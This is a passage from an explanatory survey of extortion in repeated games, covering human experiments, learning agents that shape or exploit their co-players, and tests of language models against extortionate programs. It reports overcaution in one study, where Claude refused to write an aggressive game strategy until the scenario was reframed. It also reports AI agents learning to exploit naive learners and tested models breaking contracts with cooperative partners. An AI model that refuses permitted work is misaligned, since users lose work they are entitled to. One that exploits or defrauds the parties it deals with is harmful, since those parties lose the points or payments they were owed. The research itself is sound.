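They used a different game, in which a truster and a trustee choose at the same time. If the truster defects, both get 1. If both cooperate, both get 4. If only the truster cooperates, the trustee gets 6 and the truster gets 0. When the trustee cooperates with probability q, a truster who cooperates expects 4q, which is more than the 1 from defecting if q is above a quarter. The trustee can therefore extort by defecting some of the time while keeping q above a quarter. At q = 0.75, for example, the trustee averages 4.5 against a truster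 who always cooperates, and the truster averages 3.

Whether this can last depends on what the truster sees. A truster who sees only the trustee's last move can't tell a trustee who defects one time in four from one who always defects. If the truster forgives the last defection, the trustee does better to defect every time, and if the truster punishes it, defecting is no longer worthwhile. A truster who sees how often the trustee has cooperated can insist on a rate of, say, 75%, which gives the trustee a reason to keep to it.

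In the experiment, 112 students in Trento kept the same role for at least 20 rounds but met a new partner in each. When trusters saw only the trustee's last move, 63% of the 27 trustees cooperated at an extortionate rate but gained nothing by it, and none averaged more than 4. When trusters saw the trustee's whole record as a percentage, 10 of 29 trustees (34%) averaged more than 4. The students then submitted strategies for a computer to play, and 17 of the 29 (59%) got more than 4, but still none of the 27 did.

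None of the trusters who saw the record submitted a strategy that required full cooperation. Most commonly, they required cooperation at least half the time, and 17% accepted cooperation in only one round in four, a rate at which trusting earns no more than defecting. Responders in the ultimatum game are usually less tolerant. One likely reason is that a truster who punished a trustee would meet someone else in the next round, so any improvement in the trustee's behavior would benefit other people. The trusters had as little reason to hold out for more cooperation as the one-time opponents in Levine and Fudenberg's theory of reputation.

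### Who gives in

People gave in most readily when refusing could not improve their terms, because they knew they faced a program, would meet a different partner next, or could lose their place. They resisted most when the opponent might have been a person. This pattern fits Press and Dyson's guess about players with a theory of mind. However, habit may explain part of it, and the partners in the bonus experiment kept resisting extortioners who would not yield.

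No experiment shows the other half of the theory, in which an extortioner demands less because the opponent refuses to give in. The programs could not lower their demands, and the players competing for a bonus had a reason not to. In the pairs without a bonus, Becks and Milinski found generous players but no clear extortioners who might have lowered theirs.

In *Extortion*, Milinski (2021) estimates from such experiments that about 40% of people may be potential extortioners. The share depends heavily on the situation, and among double players it was 45% when they could replace a partner but 6% when they could not. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, groups that had to reach a shared target voted for representatives who got other groups to contribute while contributing less themselves.

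Nearly all the participants were students, and the sums were small. *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotion* (2022) had 319 online workers play against extortionate or generous programs, but it was a study of the players' emotions. Nationality does not explain the difference between the 2014 and 2016 results with programs, since Chinese students also favoured the generous program when they played 60 rounds without knowing what they faced. Stakes are harder to rule out. Holding out cost the average German student less than €4. A worker whose income depends on the other side would lose far more by holding out, but would also lose more by accepting bad terms for years, and these experiments can't show which loss matters more.

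In Dartmouth's *What Math Can Teach Us About Standing Up to Bullies*, Fu gives a labour dispute as an example of unbending play. A large company threatens to replace its suppliers, and a strike forces it to offer better terms. The replacement experiment suggests why the suppliers need to strike together. The single players could not talk to each other, and one who resisted alone could lose their place to someone else.

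## Learning algorithms that discover payoff control

The programs in those experiments followed strategies that researchers had worked out by hand. A learning algorithm instead adjusts its strategy in small steps to improve some score. Researchers have asked whether such an algorithm can discover payoff control from experience, and what happens when the other player is learning too.

*Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called an enforcer. It starts with a random strategy and learns one that fixes the relation between the two players' payoffs, even in games whose payoffs change from round to round.

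### Games whose state changes

In a stochastic game, each round has a state that determines the payoffs, and the state may change between rounds. McAvoy and colleagues give the example of a game between a blue agent and a red agent, in which blue and red coins appear in alternate rounds. An agent gets 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. If both reach for the same coin, a fair toss decides who gets it. An agent cooperates by reaching only for coins of its own colour and defects by reaching for every coin.

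Over many rounds, two cooperators average 0.5 each and two defectors average 0. A defector facing a cooperator averages 0.75, and the cooperator averages −0.25. These payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, but no single round is one, because only one agent has a choice. When the coin is blue, for example, the blue agent reaches for it under either strategy, so only the red agent has to choose.

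### From the long run to neighbouring rounds

To fix a relation between two payoffs, a player has to make some combination of them average zero. If the goal is equal payoffs, that combination is the player's own payoff minus the opponent's. Its value in a single round, called the gap, will rarely be zero.

Learning to control an average over thousands of rounds is hard, because a single move has almost no visible effect on it. McAvoy and colleagues therefore replace the long-run goal with a condition on pairs of neighbouring rounds. The condition uses a function ψ, which assigns a number to each move the enforcer can make in each state. For a game that never ends, the enforcer's strategy has to satisfy

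gap in this round = ψ(this move) − average ψ(next move)

for every state and every pair of moves. If it does, the gap averages zero in the long run, whatever the opponent does. When the rounds are added up, the ψ subtracted in each round comes back in the next, and almost everything cancels. The proof for zero-determinant strategies relied on the same cancellation, with the chance of cooperating in place of ψ. In a game with continuation probability δ, the enforcer multiplies the last term by δ and also subtracts 1 − δ times the average ψ of its opening move.

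With the usual payoffs and equal payoffs as the goal, the gap is 5 when only the opponent cooperates, −5 when only the enforcer does, and 0 otherwise. Suppose ψ is −5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. After a round in which only the opponent cooperated, the condition is 5 = 0 − average ψ(next move), so the next ψ must be −5 and the enforcer must cooperate. After a round in which only the enforcer cooperated, it is −5 = −5 − average ψ(next move), so the enforcer must defect. The same calculation for the other two outcomes completes the strategy, which is tit for tat.

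In this example, each player's move adds a separate amount to the gap, and the enforcer's next move cancels what the opponent's last move added. The same idea works in the coin game. Suppose the enforcer is blue. When the coin is blue, the enforcer ends the round 1 point ahead if the red agent leaves it alone, and 1 point behind on average if the red agent reaches for it. In the next round the coin is red, and the enforcer can fall 1 point behind by leaving it or get 1 point ahead by reaching for it. To keep the payoffs equal, the enforcer leaves the red coin if the red agent left the blue one, and reaches for it otherwise.

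In other games, the enforcer can't always cancel a gap in the next round. The function ψ can then carry the gap forward through several rounds until the enforcer can cancel it.

### How the enforcer learns

The enforcer consists of two neural networks, which are adjustable formulas with many parameters. One gives the probability of each move, based on the current state and on the state and moves of the previous round. The other gives ψ. Learning proceeds as follows:

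1. Both networks start with random parameters.
2. The enforcer plays a game of random length against some opponent.
3. For each pair of neighbouring rounds, the program computes the difference between the two sides of the condition.
4. It changes the parameters of both networks slightly, in the direction that makes this difference smaller.
5. The enforcer keeps what it has learned and starts a new game.

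The enforcer adjusts its strategy only to satisfy the condition, not to increase its own earnings. It therefore doesn't need a skilled opponent, only one whose moves vary enough. It does need to know both players' payoffs in every round.

### What the enforcer learned

In the main test, the enforcer aimed for equal payoffs in the usual prisoner's dilemma against 100 opponents in succession, each with a random memory-one strategy. Games lasted 100 rounds on average (δ = 0.99), so the enforcer played about 10,000 rounds in total.

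McAvoy and colleagues judged the result by the set of payoff pairs that opponents could reach against the enforcer's strategy. They proved that Press and Dyson's result about longer memories also holds when the state changes, so considering only opponents who remember one round is enough to map the set. Before training, the set covered a wide area, and a selfish opponent could exploit the enforcer. Training shrank it almost to a line from (1, 1) to (3, 3), and the strategy ended up close to tit for tat. Training in the coin game gave a similar result.

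They then used the three-move game that Dimou and McAvoy also studied, in which a player can defect, cooperate mildly (give up 1) or cooperate fully (give up 2.5). Two mild cooperators get 2 each, while two full cooperators get only 1.5 each. When they trained an enforcer for equal payoffs, the two players' payoffs again fell on a line, with its upper end at 2 each. An opponent who wants more points therefore has an incentive to cooperate mildly, although nothing in the training identified this as the efficient choice.

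McAvoy and colleagues next trained the enforcer toward a generous goal that no strategy can guarantee, which was to fall short of a payoff of 2 by twice as much as the opponent. If the opponent cooperates fully, the enforcer's most generous reply is to cooperate fully too. Both then fall short by 0.5, whereas the goal requires the enforcer to fall short by 1. Training still produced a useful strategy. The reachable payoffs covered an area instead of a line, but the opponent still did best when both players cooperated mildly and got 2 each.

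Enforcing a linear relation between the two players' payoffs has an advantage if the opponent may stop learning at any time, because each improvement in the opponent's payoff also improves the enforcer's. Without such a relation, a player may do badly while the opponent learns. McAvoy and colleagues illustrate this with win-stay lose-shift. A selfish learner facing that strategy eventually cooperates, but slowly, and the payoff of the player using it can fall in the meantime. Against tit for tat, both payoffs rise throughout.

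In the last test, several empty rounds, in which every move had a payoff of zero, followed each ordinary round of the prisoner's dilemma. An enforcer that looks back only one round can still respond to the last ordinary round, because it can use moves in the empty rounds to carry the information forward without affecting payoffs.

The opponent in this test also learned, by repeatedly changing its strategy in whatever direction seemed to raise its own payoff. Both players' payoffs rose on average over 100 runs. In some runs the opponent made little progress, even though the enforcer's strategy already rewarded it for cooperating. Making cooperation the opponent's best choice therefore doesn't guarantee that it will learn to cooperate.

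### What limits the enforcer

McAvoy and colleagues describe the enforcer as effectively removing itself from the game. Once it has learned its strategy, it must stick to that strategy and rely on the opponent to raise both players' payoffs. Its power therefore depends on commitment, as does that of Press and Dyson's extortioner.

The experiments covered only two agents and a handful of states, and the agents' roles had to be interchangeable, so that neither had a built-in advantage. McAvoy and colleagues treat equal payoffs as a stand-in for fairness, which makes sense only under that condition. It would make less sense between, say, an employer and a worker with different stakes in the deal.

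The same algorithm could target extortion instead of equality by using a different combination of the payoffs. McAvoy and colleagues chose equality partly because two extortioners with fixed strategies end up defecting.

### Taking advantage of a learner

A player can also plan its moves around how its opponent learns. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, studied how much a player can earn this way. Over a long game, a no-regret learner does almost as well as it would have done by repeating any single move against the same sequence of opposing moves. Many standard learning algorithms have this property.

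The other player, whom Deng and colleagues call the optimizer, can stick to a fixed mix of moves, and the learner then settles on the best reply. With the right mix, the optimizer earns almost the Stackelberg value, which is what it would earn by publicly committing to that mix before the learner moved. The guarantee holds as long as each of the learner's moves is sometimes better than its alternatives.

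The optimizer can sometimes earn more by changing its behaviour partway through. In this game, simplified slightly from the one in the paper, the optimizer chooses the row and its payoff comes first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, just above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer gets a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If the optimizer plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle, so no fixed mix of actions gives the optimizer an average payoff above 0.

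Suppose instead that the optimizer plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. The learner settles on Left in the first half, and the optimizer gets 0. After the switch, Left's total soon falls below 0. Middle is now the best reply, but its total is so low after the first half that it catches up only at the very end. Right then has the highest total, 0, so the learner plays it, and the optimizer gets 2 in almost every remaining round. Over the whole game, the optimizer averages about 1 per round.

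This trick works against learners that favour whichever move has the best total so far, as several popular algorithms do. Some learners also check, for each move, whether another would have done better in the rounds where they played it. Such a learner would find that Middle beat Right by 1 in every round of the second half. Deng and colleagues proved that no optimizer can average more than the Stackelberg value against these learners. The same limit applies to every no-regret learner that has only two moves.

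In the prisoner's dilemma, the optimizer gains nothing from this. A no-regret learner compares moves as if its own choices didn't affect how the opponent plays. Defecting earns it 1 or 2 points more than cooperating in every round, so it ends up defecting almost all the time, even against tit for tat. Extortion works only on a learner that compares whole strategies by playing each one against an opponent who reacts.

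Later work added further limits. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that an optimizer can also find the best commitment by playing against a no-regret learner, but the number of rounds it needs may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In one family of games, the optimizer needs far longer against learners that go by totals than against the more careful kind. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the optimizer can't secure the Stackelberg value, and proves a weaker guarantee for games with several learners. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) measures how far an optimizer falls short of the Stackelberg value while trying to steer the learner.

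### Agents that shape a co-player's learning

When two independent learning programs play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they usually end up defecting, because each learns as if the other's strategy were fixed. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). A LOLA agent calculates how its strategy would change the opponent's next learning step and adjusts its strategy to steer that step. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers were surprised when two LOLA agents rediscovered tit for tat.

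LOLA requires the opponent's internal parameters and learning rule. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), from 2022, instead treats a series of games, with the opponent learning between them, as one long game. It learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the highest payoff over the series, without modelling how the opponent learns.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, built awareness of the other agent's learning into a single neural network that remembers many games in a row. They also studied why this awareness sometimes leads to cooperation. Against a naive learner, which ignores the other's learning, an aware agent discovered extortion much like Press and Dyson's, even when it started out always defecting. Two agents that had learned to extort this way became cooperative when they then trained against each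 other.

### From varied opponents to cooperation

In those experiments, the researchers decided in advance which agents were naive and which were aware. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) that this distinction isn't necessary. Their agents were small neural networks that could see the whole history of the current game. Each game lasted 100 rounds. In each round, both agents got 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other got −1.

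Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against an opponent with a fixed, randomly chosen memory-one strategy, without being told which kind it faced. Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. The first, a standard one, makes a move more likely when it turns out better than expected. In the second, which they devised, the network learns to predict how games unfold, and the agent simulates 15 rounds ahead and favours the more promising move. With both methods, the learning agents ended up cooperating with each other.

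To find out why, Weis and colleagues tested the process one piece at a time. They first trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. Different opponents call for different replies, so the agent learned to work out which strategy it was facing and move towards the best reply during the game. Researchers call this in-context learning because the agent adapts to what it has seen without changing the network's weights, the parameters that training adjusts.

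They then froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent still adapted within each game, and the new agent learned to exploit this by drawing it into cooperation on unequal terms. With the standard method, the new agent averaged about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. With the prediction method, it averaged about 0.9, which was more than the frozen agent earned but less than mutual cooperation would have given it.

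Finally, they trained two of these extortioners against each other. Within each game, each agent's attempts at extortion pushed the other to cooperate more, and weight updates then reinforced that cooperation. In the full training mix, games against fixed strategies keep the agents adaptable, which makes them open to extortion, while games against other learners turn the extortion into cooperation.

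Weis and colleagues also found that agents trained only against other learners ended in mutual defection. So did agents that also trained against fixed opponents but were told at the start of each game whom they were facing. An agent with that information can choose its reply from the first round, so it never has to learn to adapt during a game. Without adaptation, the other player has nothing to extort, and the path to cooperation disappears.

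The evidence is weaker for the standard training method. Pairs of extortioners trained this way first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back to defection. All the networks were small, and they played only the prisoner's dilemma. Weis and colleagues suggest that large models, which already adapt in context and train on very varied material, may learn to cooperate in the same way, but did not test any.

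### Why learning extortioners leave mutual defection

Two extortioners with fixed strategies stay at mutual defection. Each one's strategy rewards the other for cooperating, but neither changes its strategy in response, as a learner would.

Suppose Row and Column both play (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), which extorts with factor 3. Column then tries cooperating 10% of the time after mutual defection and changes nothing else. Row's strategy still keeps Row's gain at three times Column's, and since the two payoffs cannot both be below 1, the experiment can't cost Column anything in the long run. The results are:

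| Who cooperates 10% of the time after mutual defection | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Column | 1.70 | 1.23 |
| Both | 1.73 | 1.73 |

Both players gain from Column's experiment, though Row gains more. If Row then makes the same change, Row's payoff rises from 1.70 to 1.73, and Column's rises much more. Each concession raises the payoff of the player who makes it, so two players who learn in small steps can move away from mutual defection.

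Row and Column keep an incentive to cooperate only as long as both punish defection. If Column began to cooperate regardless of what Row did, Row's best reply would be to defect in every round.

Meulemans and colleagues describe two pressures that have to balance. Playing against naive learners moves an agent from constant defection towards extortion, while playing against other aware agents, which do not give in so quickly, moves it from extortion towards cooperation. When they trained groups containing both kinds of agent, the aware agents learned to cooperate with each other, even if they started out always defecting. Groups of aware agents alone kept defecting, because their members never saw anyone learning from one game to the next and so didn't discover that a more responsive strategy could draw others into cooperation.

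LOLA can fail in a different way, when its agents look too many learning steps ahead. A LOLA agent simulates how its opponent would change over those steps. With few steps, the simulated opponent is close to the real one, so the agent responds both to the opponent's current extortion and to the chance of shaping it, and the two agents cooperate. With 20 steps, each agent responds to a simulated opponent that has already given in. Meulemans and colleagues found that both agents then tried to extort each other and earned little. They improved the result by making each agent also respond to its opponent's current policy, and so to the extortion it was facing.

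### When one side stays exploited

The pressure is one-sided when only one player shapes the other. In the frozen-agent experiment, the extorted agent adapted within each game but could not learn from game to game that it was being extorted. Similarly, in Hilbe and colleagues' model of hosts and microbes, the side that adapted faster was exploited.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, produced an extreme case with a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. Two copies that each trained for their own payoff ended up defecting against each other and earned 1.00 each per round. The researchers then replaced one copy with a shaper, which trained on the results of five games in a row while its opponent learned after each one. The shaper ended up earning 3.96 per round and the opponent 0.10.

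That is less than the opponent would get under extortion, and less than the payoff of 1 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. The shaper cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and then reduced it again. One likely explanation is that the opponent had almost stopped trying defection by then, so it had little evidence that defecting would give it a higher payoff. The shaper had an advantage against opponents that initially cooperated 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

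*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a learned rule called DUOS, which updates an agent's strategy using only that agent's own experience. DUOS and a naive learner both began by cooperating in about half of the rounds. After 50 games of 20 rounds, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When DUOS was instead fixed at its final strategy from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The exploitation therefore depended on DUOS changing its strategy over time, whereas a zero-determinant extortioner can use the same strategy throughout.

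Shaping doesn't always hurt the learner. In a game where two agents harvest apples and must clean a river to keep the apples growing, agents trained by Meulemans and colleagues got naive partners to do more of the cleaning. The naive partners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained with other methods, partly because they and the shaping agents attacked each other less.

If both sides have learned only to exploit, they can do worse than naive learners. Lee and colleagues tested this in Chicken, where two players who swerve get 3 each and two who go straight get 0. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. Agents trained with M-FOS and with SHAPER, a later method, went straight against DUOS, which also went straight, so they mostly crashed. M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only against naive learners, and they also had the lowest scores in Chicken when playing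 copies of themselves.

Training partners also affected M-FOS's results in the prisoner's dilemma. The M-FOS agent trained against naive learners scored second-lowest of nine entrants when it played a copy of itself. A version whose training gradually added games against another M-FOS learner scored higher than all nine and cooperated almost fully from the first game.

Two copies of DUOS also cooperated with each other, in 93.4% of rounds overall and 99.8% by the end. This is weaker evidence that selfish agents learn to cooperate. When DUOS trained against itself, its score was the average of both players' payoffs, which removed the conflict between the copies.

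### Training language models to cooperate

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that several open language models, which start out inclined to cooperate, became greedy when trained against each other for their own reward. This happened in all three games of the study, which included a repeated prisoner's dilemma with its name removed and its moves relabelled A and B. The resulting agents could exploit a stronger model that had not had this training. This can happen without any malicious choice by developers, since each agent only learned to raise its own score.

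Piche and colleagues then used a method called Advantage Alignment, which trains an agent to show a kind of reciprocity. Training strengthens the moves that help the other player when the agent has recently done better than expected, and weakens them when it has done worse.

The models learned to cooperate with each other and to punish greedy players. When Piche and colleagues froze one of these models and trained a selfish agent against it, the agent failed to exploit it and moved towards cooperation, much as a selfish opponent does against an enforcer.

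The method needs the other player's rewards during training, though not afterwards. Separate companies training competing agents might not share them. Lee and colleagues also tried to reproduce the original, small-network version of Advantage Alignment, but left it out of their comparison because their reproduction failed a check against the published results.

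## Language models against extortionate opponents

Piche and colleagues trained language models to cooperate with each other and to punish greedy players. Other researchers test models without further training. They describe the game in a prompt, show the model the moves so far and ask for its next move. Any change in the model's behaviour during a game is therefore in-context learning. Weis and colleagues found that this kind of learning left their agents open to extortion.

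### Five open models and four programs

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested language models against the two extortionate and two generous programs that Hilbe and colleagues had used with German students. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program, with the usual payoffs, and was prompted to maximize its total score.

The five models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B are instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests, and answer without much deliberation. The other three are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering.

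Jung and colleagues used two measures, which the table gives in percentage points. The first is a model's cooperation rate with the generous programs minus its rate with the extortionate ones. The second is its cooperation rate after mutual cooperation minus its rate after a round in which the program had exploited it.

| Model | Type | Generous minus extortionate | Drop after exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
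| Qwen3 8B | Reasoning | 53 | 93 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B | Reasoning | 33 | 47 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Reasoning | 2 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Instruction-tuned | 7 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | −12 | −28 |

The German students would score 34 on the first measure, since they cooperated in 68% of rounds with generous programs and 34% with extortionate ones. The DeepSeek model scored close to that, and Qwen3 8B distinguished more sharply between the two kinds of program. Its 93-point drop means it cooperated at least 93% of the time after mutual cooperation and at most 7% of the time after the program had exploited it.

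Llama, by contrast, cooperated more with the extortionate programs than with the generous ones. It also cooperated more often after the program had exploited it than after both had cooperated. Jung and colleagues call this passive compliance and see it as typical of instruction-tuned models, although Gemma retaliated a little.

The first measure is a difference, so a model that always cooperates and a model that always defects would both score zero. Average payoffs help distinguish them. Against the extortionate programs, the reasoning models mostly ended up near mutual defection, with each player getting about 1 point per round. The instruction-tuned models' results were more scattered, and the program outscored them more often.

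### When compliance pays

Passive compliance earns more points than refusing against these programs, although Jung and colleagues treat it as a failure because it leaves a model open to exploitation. A player who cooperates in all 30 rounds with the strong extortioner gets about 55 points on average, and the extortioner gets about 113. If the player always defects, both get 30. The programs couldn't lower their demands, so a model that held out only lost points. The models had no way to know the demands were fixed, because the prompt described the opponent only as a co-player.

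Llama's behaviour wasn't a good reply to the programs either, because it cooperated less with the generous ones. Against a strongly generous program, steady cooperation earns 3 points per round, while steady defection earns only about 2.2.

The prompt also announced that the game would last exactly 30 rounds, whereas the students had not known the length of theirs. This may explain some of the reasoning models' defection, because a model that reasons backwards from a known last round would defect throughout. That argument assumes an opponent who reasons the same way. These programs respond to cooperation until the end, so the best plan against them is to cooperate until the last round and then defect.

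### Reasoning one round at a time

Qwen3 8B's written reasoning suggests a simpler mistake. By round 3 of one game, the model had defined p as the probability that the opponent would cooperate. It calculated that cooperating would earn 3p points and defecting 4p + 1, which is larger for every p, so it defected. In round 14 it estimated from the record that p was about 0.5 and reached the same conclusion, with 3 points for defecting and 1.5 for cooperating.

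The arithmetic is correct for a single round, but it treats p as fixed even though the opponent's next move depends on the model's current one. No-regret learners make the same error.

Jung and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, reminding the model that the best move in a single round might not give the highest total over the whole game. Qwen3 8B's gap between generous and extortionate programs rose from 53 to 80 points, while its drop after exploitation barely changed, from 93 to 91. Cooperation with the generous programs now stayed high throughout the game, but cooperation with the extortionate ones still collapsed within a few rounds. The reminder therefore made the model better at reciprocating but not at maximizing its points, which would have required cooperating with the extortionate programs too.

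Llama's gap hardly changed, from −12 to −10. Jung and colleagues tried the reminder only on these two models. Their summary table makes the effect look about twice as large as it was, because it compares Qwen3 8B's result with the average for all three reasoning models before the reminder, which was 29.

### Recent commercial models

Larger models refuse extortion more firmly. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds against scripted opponents that used an extortionate or a generous zero-determinant strategy. The prompt presented the game as an investment choice and the opponent as a participant from an online pool. Each player got 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the cooperator got 2.

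Across 540 games, the models cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous opponents and 18% with extortionate ones. This gap of 73 percentage points is more than twice the gap for the students, although the payoffs and the length of the game were different.

In the examples de Melo and colleagues print, all three models explain their refusal as tit for tat. After the opponent's first defection, Claude wrote that it would defect too, and would cooperate again if the opponent did. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its decision, but this one fits the results. Against the strong extortioner the students faced, a strict tit-for-tat player would cooperate in only about two of 20 rounds before both settled into defection.

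The researchers also varied the opponent's stated reputation and the facial expressions the model saw after each round. A good reputation raised cooperation from 42% to 62%, while expressions had little effect. Older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) also favoured generous opponents, but reputation influenced GPT-4o almost as much as the opponent's play did.

The older models also cooperated only about 60% of the time in a control game where cooperating was always the better move. GPT-4o justified one defection there by noting that both players had defected in the previous round. Some of the older models' apparent retaliation may therefore have been imitation. The newer models cooperated every time in the control game.

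The newer models differed most in the last round against a generous opponent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini 3's choice depended on reputation and expressions. De Melo and colleagues point out that an opponent who knows which model it is facing could time its defection accordingly.

These three are the newest models that researchers have tested against extortionate programs. Developers have since released stronger models, but the evidence on those comes from other situations. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested agents, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, as customers and suppliers under a contract. When the other side broke the contract immediately, the agents responded in kind in at least 89.5% of those games. They also often broke contracts with cooperative partners. GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 90% of its games as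 a customer, usually by withholding the last payment after all the goods had arrived, much as GPT-5.2 defected in the last round.

*From Apology to Action* (2026) examined what happens after one agent has exploited another, when agents can apologize and pay compensation before they choose again. The exploited agent then defected in 59 of 60 trials with Mistral's model, 39 with Gemini, 28 with Claude and 2 with GPT-5.5. In the trials where a GPT-5.5 agent had been the exploiter, it paid compensation 29 times out of 30, and mutual cooperation followed each time, so GPT-5.5's low defection count doesn't show that it tolerates exploitation. The experiment can't show whether the payment caused the cooperation.

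### Mistaking retaliation for hostility

A model that retaliates still has to recognize when the other side is only retaliating. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B play 250 games of 30 rounds against five kinds of fixed opponent, with the usual payoffs. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and stated a 70% chance of another round. The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and measured its current judgement of which opponent it faced and which move it was about to make.

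By the end of its reasoning, the model correctly identified constant defectors 96% of the time and constant cooperators 88% of the time, and it usually exploited the cooperators. It identified tit for tat only about half the time, and reasoning made its play against that strategy worse. The probability that it chose the best move, cooperation, fell from 71% before reasoning to 35% after.

The model's confusion starts when it defects and tit for tat copies it. The record then fills with mutual defection, and the model increasingly mistakes the opponent for a constant defector. In almost 95% of the rounds where it ended with the wrong answer about tit for tat, it had the right one earlier in its reasoning. In one round, the network's internal activity pointed to words such as "exploit" about 600 tokens (word fragments) before they appeared in the written reasoning.

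This mistake loses points because it's easy to restore cooperation with tit for tat. A player stuck in mutual defection can cooperate once, losing 1 point, and return to 3 points per round. With a 70% chance of another round each time, a player who does this and keeps cooperating expects 7 points from then on, compared with 3.3 for one who keeps defecting.

An extortioner is even easier to mistake for a constant defector, because it opens by defecting and never cooperates after mutual defection. To discover that cooperating can raise its score, a player has to cooperate with an opponent that keeps defecting. Against the strong extortioner, the player loses 1 point by doing this, and the extortioner then cooperates in the next round with probability 0.54. Even a player who immediately returns to defecting gains about 2.2 points on average from that chance. Tirapongprasert and colleagues didn't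 test extortioners, but the same error could help explain why reasoning models end up near mutual defection against them.

### Strategies that models write

A model can also write a complete strategy before the game starts instead of deciding round by round, which lets its owner inspect the strategy in advance. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each for every style of prompt. They turned the strategies into code and ran matches of 1,000 rounds with the usual payoffs.

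Cooperative and neutral strategies typically began by cooperating and then played roughly tit for tat. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies outscored them. With the basic prompt, an aggressive strategy averaged 2.09 points per round against a cooperative one, which averaged 1.55, but two cooperative strategies averaged 3 each. Claude's aggressive strategies gained almost no advantage, averaging 1.42 to their opponents' 1.41. Claude also often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about academics sharing research, until the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

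GPT-4o's aggressive strategies don't necessarily disappear despite their low payoff. Against another aggressive strategy they got 1.81, while a cooperative strategy would get 1.55. Willis and colleagues simulated populations of 12 players in which successful strategies were more likely to spread. When a third of the players began as aggressive, aggression took over in 14% of runs. When two thirds did, it took over in 66%, about what chance alone would produce. For Claude, the figures were 4% and 36%. Random errors generally helped the aggressive strategies, because an opponent can't tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one.

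*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeated the test with newer models. The table shows how often each side cooperated when a model's cooperative strategies met its own aggressive ones.

| Model that wrote the strategies | Cooperative side | Aggressive side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 26% |
| Claude 4.6 | 29.8% | 29.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.8% | 8.7% |
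| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.0% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2.6% | 2.5% |

With the usual payoffs, the player who cooperates less leads per round by five times the difference between the two cooperation rates. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies therefore led by about half a point, while those of the newer models had almost no lead. The newer models' cooperative strategies were about equally hard to exploit, but the two sides still cooperated in most rounds of Gemini 3.1 Pro's matches and almost always defected in GPT-5.4 Mini's.

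### What a cooperation rate hides

To identify the rule behind a model's moves, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained a classifier on simulated games between four standard strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat, and win-stay lose-shift. They then applied it to ten-round games between language models. Among games labelled with high confidence, the most common label was win-stay lose-shift for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%), and always cooperate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (31.7%). GPT-4o had the lowest share of games labelled always defect, at 10.2%.

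We can learn little from such labels about whether a model yields to extortion. If both players cooperate for ten rounds, their moves fit always cooperate, tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift equally well, and only a defection by the opponent would separate the three. Many of the same researchers later checked how well the labels fit. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found that about 95% of the games labeled tit for tat and 97% of those labeled win-stay lose-shift matched none of the four rules exactly.

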